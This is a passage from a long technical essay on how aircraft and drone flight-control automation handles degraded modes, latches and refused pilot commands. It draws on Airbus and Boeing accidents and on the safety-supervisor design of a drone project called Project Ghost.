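The crew could have switched off the air data half of the faulty unit with a pushbutton, which would probably have removed the false angles, but nothing they saw gave them a good reason to. After the dives, the airline's maintenance staff noticed that the messages all involved the faulty unit, but they suggested switching off one of the flight-control computers instead. The crew did, and the alarms continued.

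The aircraft had automatically switched to alternate law during the second dive. It stayed in that mode until landing and did not dive again. The captain flew by hand for the remaining 47 minutes, using the standby instruments. The ATSB judged the crew's responses timely and appropriate. Airbus later gave crews a procedure for the fault and redesigned the software.

### A reset on AirAsia 8501

Those who want aircraft to refuse such commands would choose AirAsia 8501 as their example. On 28 December 2014, an Airbus A320 was cruising at 32,000 feet with 162 people on board when the device that limits rudder movement began to fail because of a cracked solder joint. The fault had occurred 23 times in the previous year, according to DW.

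The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, reconstructs the flight. The fault set off a caution four times in about 15 minutes. The first three times, the crew followed the displayed procedure by switching two computers off and on again, one at a time, and the limiter started working again.

After the fourth caution, the crew responded differently. The recorded data resembled the pattern from three days earlier, when the captain had watched an engineer pull the computers' circuit breakers on the ground. The captain had asked whether he could do the same if the problem came back. The engineer said he could whenever the display instructed it, but the displayed procedure used the pushbuttons, not the circuit breakers.

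Both computers lost power within 17 seconds of each other. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, the aircraft went into alternate law, and the rudder moved two degrees to the left. The co-pilot first moved his stick nine seconds after the autopilot disconnected, by which time the aircraft had rolled to 54 degrees. He then mostly pulled back, and the aircraft climbed steeply to about 38,000 feet and stalled. He was still pulling back when the recording ended.

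Coordination in the cockpit broke down too. AVweb's *Air Asia Report* says the captain called "pull down", which the co-pilot took as an instruction to pull, and that the captain never properly took over. The captain had practised recovery from such an upset on a Boeing 737, but neither his record nor his training on the A320 included it.

The crew seem to have reset the two computers to get rid of a recurring caution, not to choose a worse mode, and they lost the protections as a side effect. Seven weeks earlier, the Lufthansa crew had asked their technicians whether they could reset the same two computers simultaneously. The technicians said yes, but told them it would put the aircraft into alternate law.

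A supervisor probably could not have refused the AirAsia command, because a circuit breaker cuts the power to the computer directly. AINonline's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015) reports that KNKT instead recommended, among other measures, that Airbus give pilots a way to manage multiple and repeated cautions.

### What each crew had to go on

| | Lufthansa 1829 | Qantas 72 | AirAsia 8501 |
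|---|---|---|---|
| State of the aircraft before alternate law | Level only while the pilot pulled back | Normal response to the stick, apart from two sudden dives | Normal flight on autopilot |
| What the displays showed | Fast-moving speed markings; a fault message for the healthy sensor | Contradictory alarms; a fault in the wrong half of the unit | The right fault, with a procedure that had worked three times |
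| Help from outside the cockpit | Technicians identified the frozen sensors and predicted alternate law | Technicians noticed the common unit but suggested a different switch | None in flight; an engineer's remark three days earlier |
| How alternate law came about | The crew chose it | Automatically | As a side effect of the reset |
| Time in alternate law | 50 minutes, then a safe landing | 47 minutes, then a safe landing | Under 4 minutes, then the crash |

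The AirAsia crew was the only one with an accurate fault message and the only one to make matters worse. They needed to know what the reset would do to the rest of the aircraft, and better information about the fault would not have saved them.

Alternate law alone doesn't explain the AirAsia crash, since the other two crews flew in it for most of an hour. The Lufthansa crew entered it in level flight, after a warning, and spent the time before landing getting used to it, whereas the AirAsia crew entered it without apparent preparation as the aircraft was starting to roll. Losing stall protection mattered because the co-pilot kept pulling back on the sidestick, the kind of error that protection is designed to contain.

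### When permission to degrade helps

These cases suggest that allowing a degrading command helps when the command removes the part causing the danger. Switching off air data stopped the Lufthansa protection from acting on false readings. The AirAsia reset was meant to clear a fault that was not endangering the aircraft at the time, but it removed working protections.

The pilot also has to know which functions the command will remove, and be able to fly without them. A display could list those functions before the pilot confirms the command. On Lufthansa 1829, the crew got this information in a text message from the ground.

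Permission to override the automation is of little use when the danger passes before the pilots can act. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down for four to five seconds after a fault in a flight-control computer, and the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* (2026). Airbus traced the fault to a combination of hardware and software that was vulnerable to solar flares, and EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. Only better design can protect passengers from faults as brief as this one and the first Qantas dive.

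When there is time for a procedure, it works best if the pilot can recognise when to use it without finding the cause of the fault. The 2014 directive used a simple trigger: the nose keeps dropping even though the pilot is pulling back fully. EASA withdrew the procedure once the software could handle the fault. A designer who permits a degrading command could likewise record which fault it is meant for, and review the permission when that fault is fixed.

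Project Ghost's low-texture rule only partly meets these conditions. A pilot who can see the drone directly has information the camera lacks and may be right to demand a sudden dodge, but one watching only the camera picture has less to add. A fast spin also blurs that picture for both the pilot and the software.

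## Why a pilot cannot switch a disabled tier back on

A pilot can put a Project Ghost drone into a worse mode at will, but can return it to a better one only when the safety supervisor allows it. Project Ghost states this rule in words. The following formula is shorthand for it and does not appear in the project's records:

*active tier* = min(*supervisor's ceiling*, *pilot's ceiling*)

Each ceiling is the highest-numbered tier, from T1 to T3, that the supervisor or the pilot allows to fly the drone. T0 is always active, so the formula leaves it out. The supervisor's ceiling is 3 in nominal mode, 2 in most degraded modes and 1 when perception is dead. A pilot who lets the planner fly has a ceiling of 3. Taking the sticks lowers it to 2, because stick input ranks with T2.

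The active tier is the lower of the pilot's ceiling and the supervisor's, so either can lower it alone, but both must agree to raise it. If the pilot sets a ceiling above the supervisor's, the active tier doesn't change. The supervisor cannot raise the tier alone either, because the planner stays off while the pilot flies by hand.

### A request that comes too early

Suppose a drone is flying a mission along a patterned wall that changes to plain white plaster. The times are illustrative, and the thresholds are Project Ghost's defaults.

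| Time | Event | Supervisor's ceiling | Pilot's ceiling | Active tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The planner flies the mission | 3 | 3 | T3 |
| 10 s | The camera has found only 22 trackable points for half a second | 2 | 3 | T2 |
| 12 s | The pilot takes the sticks | 2 | 2 | T2 |
| 16 s | The camera finds 34 points, and the pilot asks the planner to take over | 2 | Asks for 3, refused | T2 |
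| 20 s | The camera has found 50 points for a fifth of a second | 3 | 2 | T2 |
| 21 s | The pilot asks again | 3 | 3 | T3 |

The refusal at 16 seconds may puzzle the pilot, because the drone would not have entered low-texture mode with 34 points, but it needs 45 points to leave that mode.

Project Ghost rejects an early hand-back and sends an event with the drone's current mode. When the inertial sensors saturate, however, it postpones certain stick inputs instead of rejecting them. A rejected hand-back presumably lapses, so the pilot has to request it again. That is safer than storing the request, because a stored request could put the planner in charge several seconds later, when the pilot is halfway through a turn and has forgotten asking.

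### What a command cannot supply

The rule exists because each tier depends on certain conditions that a command does not create. Project Ghost explains the refusal by saying, "Pilot cannot will them into existence." Pressing the button does not correct a bad position estimate, and the planner would still steer by it.

Each tier needs less information than the one above it, so a drone that meets the conditions for T3 can drop to T2 or T1 at any moment. A drone in T1 or T2 may not have the information it needs to move up.

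This argument has two weak points. First, the supervisor may be wrong about the conditions, for instance because a smear on the lens hides texture that the pilot can see. A wrong refusal does little harm if the pilot can fly the drone home by hand, but much more if the drone is out of sight. Second, a lower level of automation has conditions too. Flying by hand requires a pilot who can see, has time and is strong enough to move the controls. Designers tend to treat manual control as always available, but it may not have been on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

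### Latches and release conditions

A supervisor that turns a function off also needs a rule for turning it back on. A monitor without a latch returns control as soon as the condition that triggered it clears, while a latched monitor returns control only when its release condition is met, so its software must store its current state.

Hobbs and colleagues give several examples of release conditions. The backup may have to run for a fixed time or bring the vehicle into a particular configuration. A human operator may have to assess the problem and hand control back, or supervise a computer reset. The dive recovery of Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system on fighters, is an example of a temporary latch. The system also has to leave its own failed state once the failure is gone, so that the pilot does not lose the protection for the whole flight because of a brief sensor fault.

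Latches prevent rapid switching, which engineers call chatter. According to Hobbs and colleagues, chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant.

In Project Ghost, the release condition helps prevent rapid switching in and out of low-texture mode. The mode starts after half a second below 30 points. If the drone could leave it after a fifth of a second at 30 or more, a count wavering between 29 and 31 could make the drone slow down and speed up again every 0.7 seconds, or more than 80 times a minute. Because the exit threshold is 45, the drone stays in low-texture mode while the count wavers in that range.

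Some designs have no latch. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety layer for pilotless air taxis that makes the vehicle stop and hover if the main software has missed an obstacle in its path. The published decision rule runs again whenever the detections from either the main software or the safety layer change, and it lets the main software resume as soon as the two sets agree. The laser scanner completes ten rotations a second, so an obstacle that the main software detects only intermittently could start and stop the descent several times within a second. The advantage is that the air taxi loses no time once the main software has really recovered.

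This trade-off depends mostly on the hold time, which is how long the evidence has to stay good before the function is restored. A short hold time can restore a function after a chance good reading, while a long one can keep it off when the pilot could use it. Some airliner functions stay off until landing, whereas Project Ghost suspends its upper tiers for 0.2 seconds when the inertial sensors saturate, which suits a drone that can hit a wall in three seconds.

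### Airbus's control laws

Airbus's control laws are ordered in levels, like Project Ghost's tiers. The aircraft's computers switch to a lower level when they lose information they need. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, on the loss of Air France flight 447 describes the A330's version.

| Law | Fore-and-aft stick commands | Sideways stick commands | Protections |
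|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Rate of roll | Limits on pitch, bank, load factor, speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Rate of roll | Fewer limits; a stall warning in place of the angle-of-attack limit |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Position of the ailerons and spoilers | Fewer limits; a stall warning in place of the angle-of-attack limit |
| Direct | Position of the elevators | Position of the ailerons and spoilers | None; the stall warning remains |

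Outside normal law, holding the stick fully back can stall the aircraft. This change, shown in the last column, matters most for a confused pilot.

Normal law depends partly on airspeed, which the A330 measures with three pitot probes, tubes that face the oncoming air and sense its pressure. The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three values. If one value differs too much from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers discard them as well and switch to alternate 2. They also switch if the value they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second.

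The reversion usually lasts for the rest of the flight. BEA studied 13 other flights on which an A330 or A340 temporarily lost reliable airspeed in cruise. On 12 of them the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight, and on one it returned to normal law. The probes recovered much sooner, and the longest continuous loss of valid airspeed was three minutes and 20 seconds.

### Air France 447

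On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, near a cluster of storms over the Atlantic. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in charge, with the one in the right-hand seat flying.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The computers changed to a variant of alternate 2 that BEA calls 2B, and never changed back.

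The aircraft began rolling right. The co-pilot moved the stick rapidly from side to side, almost from stop to stop, and also pulled back. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up, and BEA's timeline of the recorded data shows a climb of up to 5,200 feet per minute. The other co-pilot noticed that they had lost the speed readings and called out "alternate law protections". He then told his colleague several times to go down.

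The flying pilot did lower the nose. By 2:10:49 the pitch was a little above 6 degrees, the roll was under control and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees. But the aircraft had lost about 50 knots and was still climbing. Two seconds later the stall warning began to sound continuously. The thrust levers went to full power, and the pilot pulled back again.

The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall. The tail stabiliser went from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up over roughly a minute and stayed there. When the captain came back at 2:11:42, the angle of attack was passing 40 degrees and the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute.

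Around then the stall warning stopped, after 54 seconds, although the stall was getting worse. The computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, because the vanes need proper airflow to read accurately. This prevents false alarms in ordinary conditions. But in a deep stall, when the pilot pushed the nose down, the measured speeds rose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot could easily conclude from this that pushing the nose down was wrong.

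The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Everyone on board died.

Losing normal law removed the limit that would have contained this pilot's mistake, but it did not by itself upset the aircraft. BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds and found that without the pilot's inputs the aircraft would have rolled gradually, with only small changes in pitch and height. The crews of the 13 other flights also lost their autopilots, mostly flew on in alternate law, and kept their aircraft within the flight envelope.

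### Three ways back on one aircraft

Normal law was only one of the functions that Air France 447 lost when its speeds disagreed. Airbus had given others different release conditions.

| Function | When it could return | Who restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal law | Not on this flight | Nobody |
| Autopilot and autothrust | When the guidance computers had enough valid data | The crew, by pressing a button |
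| Flight directors | When at least two air data sources and two inertial sources had been valid for about one second | The computers, automatically |

The flight directors are crossbars on the pilots' displays that show which way to steer. They do not directly move the control surfaces, but a pilot may follow them when they return automatically. On this flight they disappeared and reappeared several times. At 2:10:26 they returned with a target climb rate of 6,000 feet per minute, and from 2:10:47 until 2:11:40 the target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. To follow that target in a falling aircraft, a pilot would have to raise the nose, but recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The recorded data do not show whether the pilot was following the bars. The BEA recommended that regulators review when crews should have to act before flight directors return.

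As with the formula for Project Ghost, the computers make the autopilot available and the crew decides whether to use it. The weakness is that measured speeds can agree and still be wrong. On seven of the 13 other flights, an autopilot was back on before the speed problem was over. On two of those seven, the crew re-engaged it while two of the measured speeds agreed but were both wrong. BEA warns that an autopilot in that situation could move the control surfaces in ways that do not suit the aircraft's real speed.

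### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On Air France 447, the software kept a function off even after the data it relied on had recovered, whereas a function on Ethiopian 302 came back on while its data was still false.

The 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Ethiopia's preliminary accident report, published that April, describes what happened next. Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to about 75 degrees, while the right read about 15. MCAS, which relied on the left sensor on that flight, twice moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. The first officer called for the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. When MCAS next commanded nose-down trim, the stabiliser did not move.

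The remedy worked, but it left the aircraft badly trimmed, and the crew could now adjust the trim only by turning a wheel by hand. Engine power was still at its take-off setting, and the speed rose past the aircraft's operating limit, which increased the air loads on the tail. The first officer tried the wheel and reported that it was not working.

About half a minute before the crash, the recorder shows two short nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches on the control wheel. The stabiliser moved slightly, so power must have been back on. A few seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew could not recover, and all 157 people on board died.

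The crew had turned off the trim and only the crew kept it off, since no supervisor had disabled it. In the formula, only the pilots' ceiling ever came down. The software processed the false reading as valid and never lowered its own ceiling, so MCAS could act once power returned.

A rule against re-enabling would have blocked the last nose-down movement, but it might not have saved the flight. The crew probably restored power because they could not move the trim wheel by hand and needed electric trim. On the 737 MAX, either cutout switch disconnected both MCAS and the pilots' own trim switches. The previous generation of the 737 had a separate switch for automatic trim, so a crew could stop the automation and keep electric trim. A latch that keeps a faulty function off therefore must not also disable the equipment the pilot needs to do the same job manually.

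### The latch in the redesigned 737 MAX

Boeing's redesign moved the decision from the crew to the software. The FAA's 2020 airworthiness directive, which set the terms for the aircraft's return to service, describes the changes.

The computers now compare both angle-of-attack sensors. If the readings differ by more than a threshold (5.5 degrees with the flaps up, according to Boeing), the software disables the speed trim system, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. The pilots can still use electric trim.

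A second latch applies when both sensors agree on a high angle of attack. MCAS can then act once, but not again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value. The original version had no such limit. The redesign also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so pilots can always control the pitch with the column alone.

Disabling MCAS until landing is easy to justify. With only two sensors, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which. If the readings later agree, the faulty sensor may have recovered, or it may only be passing through the right value. The crew also loses little, because MCAS matters only in unusual manoeuvres and the FAA found the aircraft stable without it.

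### Withholding a protection that has recovered

The same reasoning is less convincing for Airbus's stall protection. The experiments on startle and surprise suggest that a pilot who has just lost the autopilot and the airspeed readings is more likely than usual to mishandle the aircraft. A permanent latch removes the protection at that moment and keeps it off after the sensors have recovered. AirAsia 8501 also stalled in alternate law, so Air France 447 was not an isolated case, though the AirAsia crew had cut power to the computers.

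Releasing the latch automatically when the evidence is good enough is hard to get right, as the timing on Air France 447 shows. The left-hand speed became valid 31 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the right-hand probe had cleared after 41 seconds at the latest. The continuous stall warning began at 46 seconds. If the flight-control computers had accepted two matching speeds after one second, as the flight directors did, normal law could have returned about four seconds before the warning and would probably have prevented the stall. With a ten-second hold time, it would have returned five seconds after the warning began. Waiting for all three speeds to agree would have taken about a minute, by which time the angle of attack was around 16 degrees.

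So only a release condition that checked the data lightly would have been quick enough, and it would also have accepted the two matching but false speeds that misled crews on other flights. Restoring a protection on false data can itself be dangerous, because the protection may then act on that data, as one did on Lufthansa 1829 when sensors froze.

Better evidence from a different kind of measurement could ease this conflict. BEA calculated the aircraft's true Mach number from ground speed, wind and air temperature, and the result matched the recorded value well. An onboard computer could attempt the same check using the last wind measured before the fault, though the estimate would get worse as the wind changed.

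The other option is to leave the function off until the aircraft lands and technicians can inspect the sensor. This suits intermittent faults. On Qantas 72 the second dive came less than three minutes after the first, so a latch that released after two minutes without bad data would have let the faulty data back in before then. Resetting on the ground also avoids changing how the controls respond while the crew are flying by hand. In alternate 2, pushing the stick sideways sets the position of the ailerons, whereas in normal law it sets a rate of roll.

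Whether a disabled tier should return automatically or stay latched off until landing depends largely on whether the cause lies in the surroundings or in the equipment. A camera that fails in front of a white wall works as well as before once the wall is out of view. If Project Ghost latched its planner off until landing, the first stretch of bare plaster would end every mission, so automatic release makes sense there. A cracked sensor, however, stays cracked for the rest of the flight. Pitot icing is hard to classify because the cause is in the air and usually passes within a minute or two, but the computers detect only that the measured speeds disagree, which could also result from a broken probe.

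A designer can also split the decision, as Airbus did for the autopilot. The software raises its ceiling when the evidence is good, but the function stays off until the pilot accepts it, so the controls don't change unexpectedly. This would have done little for the co-pilots of Air France 447, who would have had to notice that the function was available and press a button within seconds, while the stall warning was sounding.

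## Limits that cannot be disarmed and commands that are refused

A supervisor can disable a tier, which takes a whole function away from the pilot, or it can leave every function running and block individual commands. Project Ghost blocks individual commands with six safety invariants, which hold in every perception mode, and a short list of vetoes, which mostly depend on the mode.

### The six invariants

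In the table, a scenario is the configuration for one flight or simulation run.

| Invariant | Default | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude ceiling | 30 m in simulation, 5 m on hardware | Climbing out of the permitted height |
| Geofence | Set in each scenario, and compulsory except in an empty simulated room | Leaving the permitted area |
| Battery age | 20 minutes, on hardware only | Flying on a battery that may run out |
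| Command freshness | 200 ms | Acting on an old command |
| Number check | Always on | Sending the motors a value that is not a finite number |
| Loss of communications | 5 seconds on hardware, no limit in simulation | Flying on when nobody can intervene |

Battery age presumably means time in use, since 20 minutes is a plausible flight for a small drone.

The number check is the only one of the six that nobody can adjust. Software that divides zero by zero gets a special value called NaN, for "not a number". NaN never counts as greater than a limit, so a thrust command of NaN could pass an ordinary maximum-thrust check. *Hardware Safety Layers*, a documentation page from another robotics project, also describes a test for such values between the control software and the motors.

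The freshness limit matters more the faster the drone flies. At 6 m/s, it travels 1.2 m in 200 ms. A simple timeout only detects that commands have stopped arriving. *Stop "Ghost Commands" on Bad Wi-Fi*, a post on a robotics forum, describes a different failure, in which the network delivers a command late. To catch this, the supervisor has to measure a command's age from when the controller sent it, not from when the drone received it.

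Any violation triggers an immediate stop or kill, chosen from a small lookup table. A wheeled robot can stop by standing still, but a multirotor has to keep its motors running and hover, which requires some estimate of its motion. The developer who wrote the forum post had built hard stops into his software and later called that an architectural mistake. He agreed with another developer that the stop command has to suit the vehicle.

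Judging by its name, the lost-communications setting cuts the motors. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at 5 m hits the ground at about 10 m/s, compared with about 24 m/s from 30 m. The low hardware ceiling therefore makes the communications limit less destructive. But if the limit refers to the link with the ground, as seems likely, it also conflicts with the project's purpose. Walls block radio signals, and a drone that cuts its motors after five seconds without contact cannot explore a building beyond radio range.

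### Why hardware may tighten the limits but not loosen them

Project Ghost allows later phases with real hardware to add stricter rules, but not to relax existing ones. On a real drone, unlike in a simulator, the limits help keep people safe, and Project Ghost plans to back them up with a hardware kill switch. The rule also keeps the simulator tests useful, because if the hardware limits lie inside the simulated ones, the drone stays within conditions that the tests could cover.

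The rule is clearest for the communications limit, which, according to the design record, nobody may loosen on hardware, and less clear for the altitude ceiling, because the scenario can also set it.

A tighter setting is not always safer, though. Shortening the communications limit from five seconds to one would turn a brief radio dropout into a crash. A ceiling below 2 m would stop the drone from completing the climb it uses to look for texture in low light. Project Ghost addresses this problem for its perception thresholds. If a developer lowers the threshold for sensor saturation, the drone enters its saturation mode more often, so the timers must get longer "to avoid spurious kills". It would make sense to check every invariant that ends in a kill for the same problem.

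The pilot can help choose the limits before take-off but cannot change them in the air. Project Ghost requires someone to configure the geofence and the return function before each hardware flight, when there is time to look at the site and check the numbers. The drawback is that the site may change after take-off.

### Limits that the owner can switch off

PX4 leaves more of these decisions to the owner. According to PX4's *Safety*, an older edition of its documentation, setting the fence's radius or height to zero turns off that part of the fence. The owner can also reduce the low-battery response to a warning and have the drone ignore a lost radio signal in selected automatic modes. In the current documentation, PX4's maximum flight time, the nearest equivalent to Project Ghost's battery limit, is off by default.

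PX4 runs on many kinds of aircraft, so its developers cannot know which limits suit all of them. A contributor called gguidone made this argument when proposing a change to how PX4 responds to an unhealthy parachute system. PX4 always returned the drone to its home point, which gguidone considered too restrictive for some missions, so the proposal lets owners choose a warning or an immediate landing instead. Flying home with a faulty parachute could, for instance, take a drone over people when there is an empty field below it. Project Ghost can keep more of its responses fixed because one developer is designing it for one kind of drone.

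An early design for an unmanned combat aircraft combined the two approaches. *Vehicle Control and Autopilot Requirements*, a briefing slide, describes a "line-in-the-sky": an altitude the operator could program in, below which the aircraft would not descend, even on command. The designers included it to guard against "heat of the moment" commands that might endanger the aircraft. The aircraft's control laws could also ignore commands that would cause a stall.

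The operator chose the altitude floor and so limited their own later commands. Someone must be able to lower or remove the floor so that the aircraft can land. If the operator could do that with one quick command, the floor would offer little protection against a hasty decision. A designer could require a separate step, such as selecting a landing mode, that takes long enough for the operator to reconsider.

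### Fences in the wrong place

A limit that nobody can disarm still depends on an accurate position estimate. Project Ghost's drone flies without GPS, so it checks the fence against its own estimate of its position. The one-degree tilt error from the corridor example would put that estimate off by more than 8 m after ten seconds of dead reckoning. The drone may then stop short of the real boundary, or cross it while its software still places it inside.

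The person configuring the fence can also make a mistake. According to PX4's older documentation, a fence's altitude can be measured from either mean sea level or the mathematical ellipsoid that satellite navigation uses. The two can differ by tens of metres, so choosing the wrong one shifts the ceiling by that much.

According to the same documentation, the owner can filter out brief position errors by setting how many measurements in a row must fall outside the fence before the drone responds. If a receiver gives five positions a second and the owner requires five in a row outside the fence, one bad reading has no effect, but a drone that crosses the fence at 10 m/s travels about another 10 m before it responds. This setting doesn't correct steady drift in the position readings or a fence in the wrong place.

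The response to a breach matters even more. If the breach is false, hovering gives the pilot time to work out what is wrong, while flight termination destroys a drone that may never have left its permitted area. PX4's older documentation describes a second setting that, for this reason, keeps flight termination off until the owner enables it, even if the owner has already selected it as the response to a breach.

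Project Ghost also has to let a drone return after it crosses a fence. If the supervisor treated every command given outside the boundary as a new violation, the pilot could never fly the drone back. A better rule would accept commands that reduce the violation, but the record does not include such a rule.

### Seven rows of vetoes

The invariants cover places, times and invalid numbers, but not commands that are dangerous only when the drone cannot see. Project Ghost added the following vetoes for those commands.

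| Pilot's command | Condition | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive manoeuvre | Visual-inertial tracking lost | Cap the rotation rate at 1.8 rad/s |
| Aggressive manoeuvre | Inertial sensors saturated | Defer: allow no rotation for the rest of the 0.2 s recovery period |
| Aggressive manoeuvre | Perception dead | Reject and descend |
| Return to launch | Perception dead | Reject and descend on the spot |
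| Return to launch | Tracking lost, and position uncertainty above 80% of the level at which the drone gives up dead reckoning | Reject and hover for 3 s, then descend if the uncertainty is still above 80% |
| Return to launch | The way home is expected to cross the geofence | Reject, hover and ask the operator to decide |
| Hand control back to the planner | Any mode except nominal | Reject |

The cap comes from Project Ghost's record on perception modes, which multiplies a base rate of 3 rad/s by 0.6. It is meant to limit drift in the estimated position, which can pass the threshold for giving up before the pilot notices a problem. The saturation row has a similar purpose, because rotating the drone while its sensors are at their limit makes the estimate worse.

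The software sorts pilot input into six kinds: ordinary manual flight, the three in the table, and requests to land or kill. With eight perception modes, that makes 48 combinations. The supervisor always intervenes in 11 of them and never in 30. The other seven all involve a return to launch, and whether the supervisor intervenes depends on the position uncertainty or the fence.

Project Ghost values the table because engineers can audit it without reading the code, but the record misdescribes it in several places. According to the record, only the rows for dead perception are hard rejections, but the table also rejects returns and hand-backs in other modes. The record rules out vetoes based on predictions of what the pilot will do, yet the fence row requires a prediction of where the drone will go. It also describes the software as needing no memory of earlier events, although one row requires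 the software to wait three seconds and check again.

The veto list also omits a cap that Project Ghost applies in aggressive-motion mode, which limits rotation to the same 1.8 rad/s. According to the record, this does not override the pilot directly, but the software applies the cap before the command reaches the motors and reports that it has clipped the pilot's command. A pilot who demands more than 3 rad/s in low texture could therefore get the full rate for only about 0.2 seconds. The list permits that manoeuvre, so an engineer who read only the list would not expect the cap.

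### One fast turn in three perception states

Suppose a pilot holds the stick sideways for one second to turn a hovering drone about its vertical axis at 2.8 rad/s. The software classifies turn commands above 2.5 rad/s as aggressive, but 2.8 rad/s is too low to start the aggressive-motion mode. With good sensing, the drone turns about 160 degrees.

| Perception state | What the supervisor does | After one second |
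|---|---|---|
| Tracking lost | Caps the rate at 1.8 rad/s | The drone has turned about 103 degrees |
| Inertial sensors saturated, with 0.1 s of the recovery period left | Defers the command for 0.1 s | The drone has turned about 144 degrees, if the sensors have recovered |
| Perception dead | Rejects the command and starts a descent | The drone has not turned, and is about 0.5 m lower |

In the first case, the drone still turns the way the pilot wants. In the second, the input is delayed, which the pilot may not notice. Project Ghost specifies that the supervisor defers the input without discarding it, but not whether the drone then follows the old stick position or the current one. The current one is the sensible choice, because an input held for the full 200 ms would reach the age at which the freshness limit applies.

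The cap can slow the drone's turn when the pilot asks for a faster one. If tracking is lost and the pilot asks for 2.4 rad/s, the command counts as ordinary flight and the drone turns at 2.4. If the pilot asks for 2.8, the drone turns at only 1.8, and the pilot may respond by pushing harder still. Applying the cap to every command while tracking is lost would remove this drop.

It is unclear whether the pilot can steer gently during the descent when perception is dead. The veto table blocks only aggressive manoeuvres, and the supervisor is supposed to refuse only what the table names. But Project Ghost suspends T2 in this mode, and stick input normally ranks as T2. This is a serious gap because a pilot standing nearby may be able to see that the drone is coming down on a staircase.

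### How return-to-launch lost its rank

Under Project Ghost's original rule, a return or kill command took on the safety supervisor's rank. After the amendment, the supervisor can refuse a return command under three rows of the table, and the only commands it may never refuse are land and kill.

The change makes sense because the commands need different information. Flying home requires an accurate position and a clear path. A drone that does not know where it is can still land, because it descends straight down, and can still carry out a kill command, which needs no information.

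The row for lost tracking is less convincing. While the drone navigates by dead reckoning, its position uncertainty grows, and only new camera data can reduce it. Unless the camera recovers during the three-second hover, the uncertainty will still be above 80% when the supervisor checks again. The pilot's request to return then ends in a landing, three seconds later and after more drift.

The automation may also be allowed to take actions that the pilot cannot command. After tracking has been lost for three seconds, Project Ghost has the drone attempt a blind return by itself and give up only when the uncertainty reaches 100% of the limit. Between 80% and 100%, the automation can continue a return that the pilot cannot request. Read literally, the rules would make a drone already flying home in that range stop and hover if its pilot pressed the return button.

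When the fence blocks the way home, the supervisor vetoes the return and explicitly leaves the decision to the operator, which no other veto does. For example, if the permitted area is L-shaped, with the drone at one end and its take-off point at the other, the straight line between them crosses the fence, but the pilot can fly around the corner by hand or land where the drone is.

### Land and kill

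Project Ghost's supervisor may replace a landing with a kill if the drone is about to hit the ground, but it may not refuse either command. The strongest reason to always obey a kill command is that a propeller may be close to someone's hand. The supervisor cannot reliably detect this, and refusing the command for even a second could injure the person.

The same guarantee makes an accidental kill command very dangerous. One of the ArduPilot incidents described earlier involved a switch nobody had meant to use, and the aircraft fell about 20 m. A pilot who requests a landing by mistake has time to notice, because descending from the 5 m ceiling at 0.5 m/s takes around ten seconds, compared with one second for a fall from that height.

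PX4 gives the pilot five seconds to reverse the kill switch, but an object in free fall drops more than 120 m in that time. On most flights, the drone would hit the ground well before then, so the pilot has to react much faster.

A machine can also send the kill command. *Safety*, a setup guide from the chip company NXP, describes a radio receiver configured to shut the drone down when the receiver loses its signal, as a last resort against the drone flying away. According to the guide, PX4 should detect the lost signal itself and ignore the receiver's kill command. Project Ghost's supervisor could not refuse a command that appeared to come from the pilot, so with a receiver configured this way, a brief dropout could stop the motors at once instead of after the five seconds in the communications limit.

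Since the supervisor must obey, protection against mistakes has to come from the controls and the aircraft. The switch could have a cover, or the pilot could have to hold it for a moment, though the delay would partly defeat its purpose. ArduPilot's *Safety Switch* describes a setting for whether a physical safety button on the drone works while the drone is armed. A parachute can reduce the harm from a kill at height, but the software has to release it, and PX4 does so only for flight termination. According to PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration*, the ground station or an onboard computer can also order termination.

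### Sudden refusals against fading control

Project Ghost considered reducing the pilot's authority smoothly as position uncertainty grew. It rejected the idea because the result would be harder to predict and test, and the pilot would only notice that "the pilot stick feels mushy". The developer expects pilots to over-correct when the stick feels sluggish, which is when the drone can least tolerate it.

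Other engineers prefer gradual intervention. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation with a crewed one. They chose a monitor that adjusts commands instead of one that switches to a backup, partly because adjusting commands is a smoother way to intervene. Guardrails, the blending system tested on a modified F-16, also intervenes gradually.

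Both positions can be right, because the two designs respond to different quantities. Guardrails responds to how close the aircraft is to a boundary, such as an altitude the pilot can read on an instrument, and turning away restores control. Project Ghost responds to position uncertainty, which a pilot cannot see from outside the drone or reduce simply by moving the stick the other way, so fading control would be much harder to understand.

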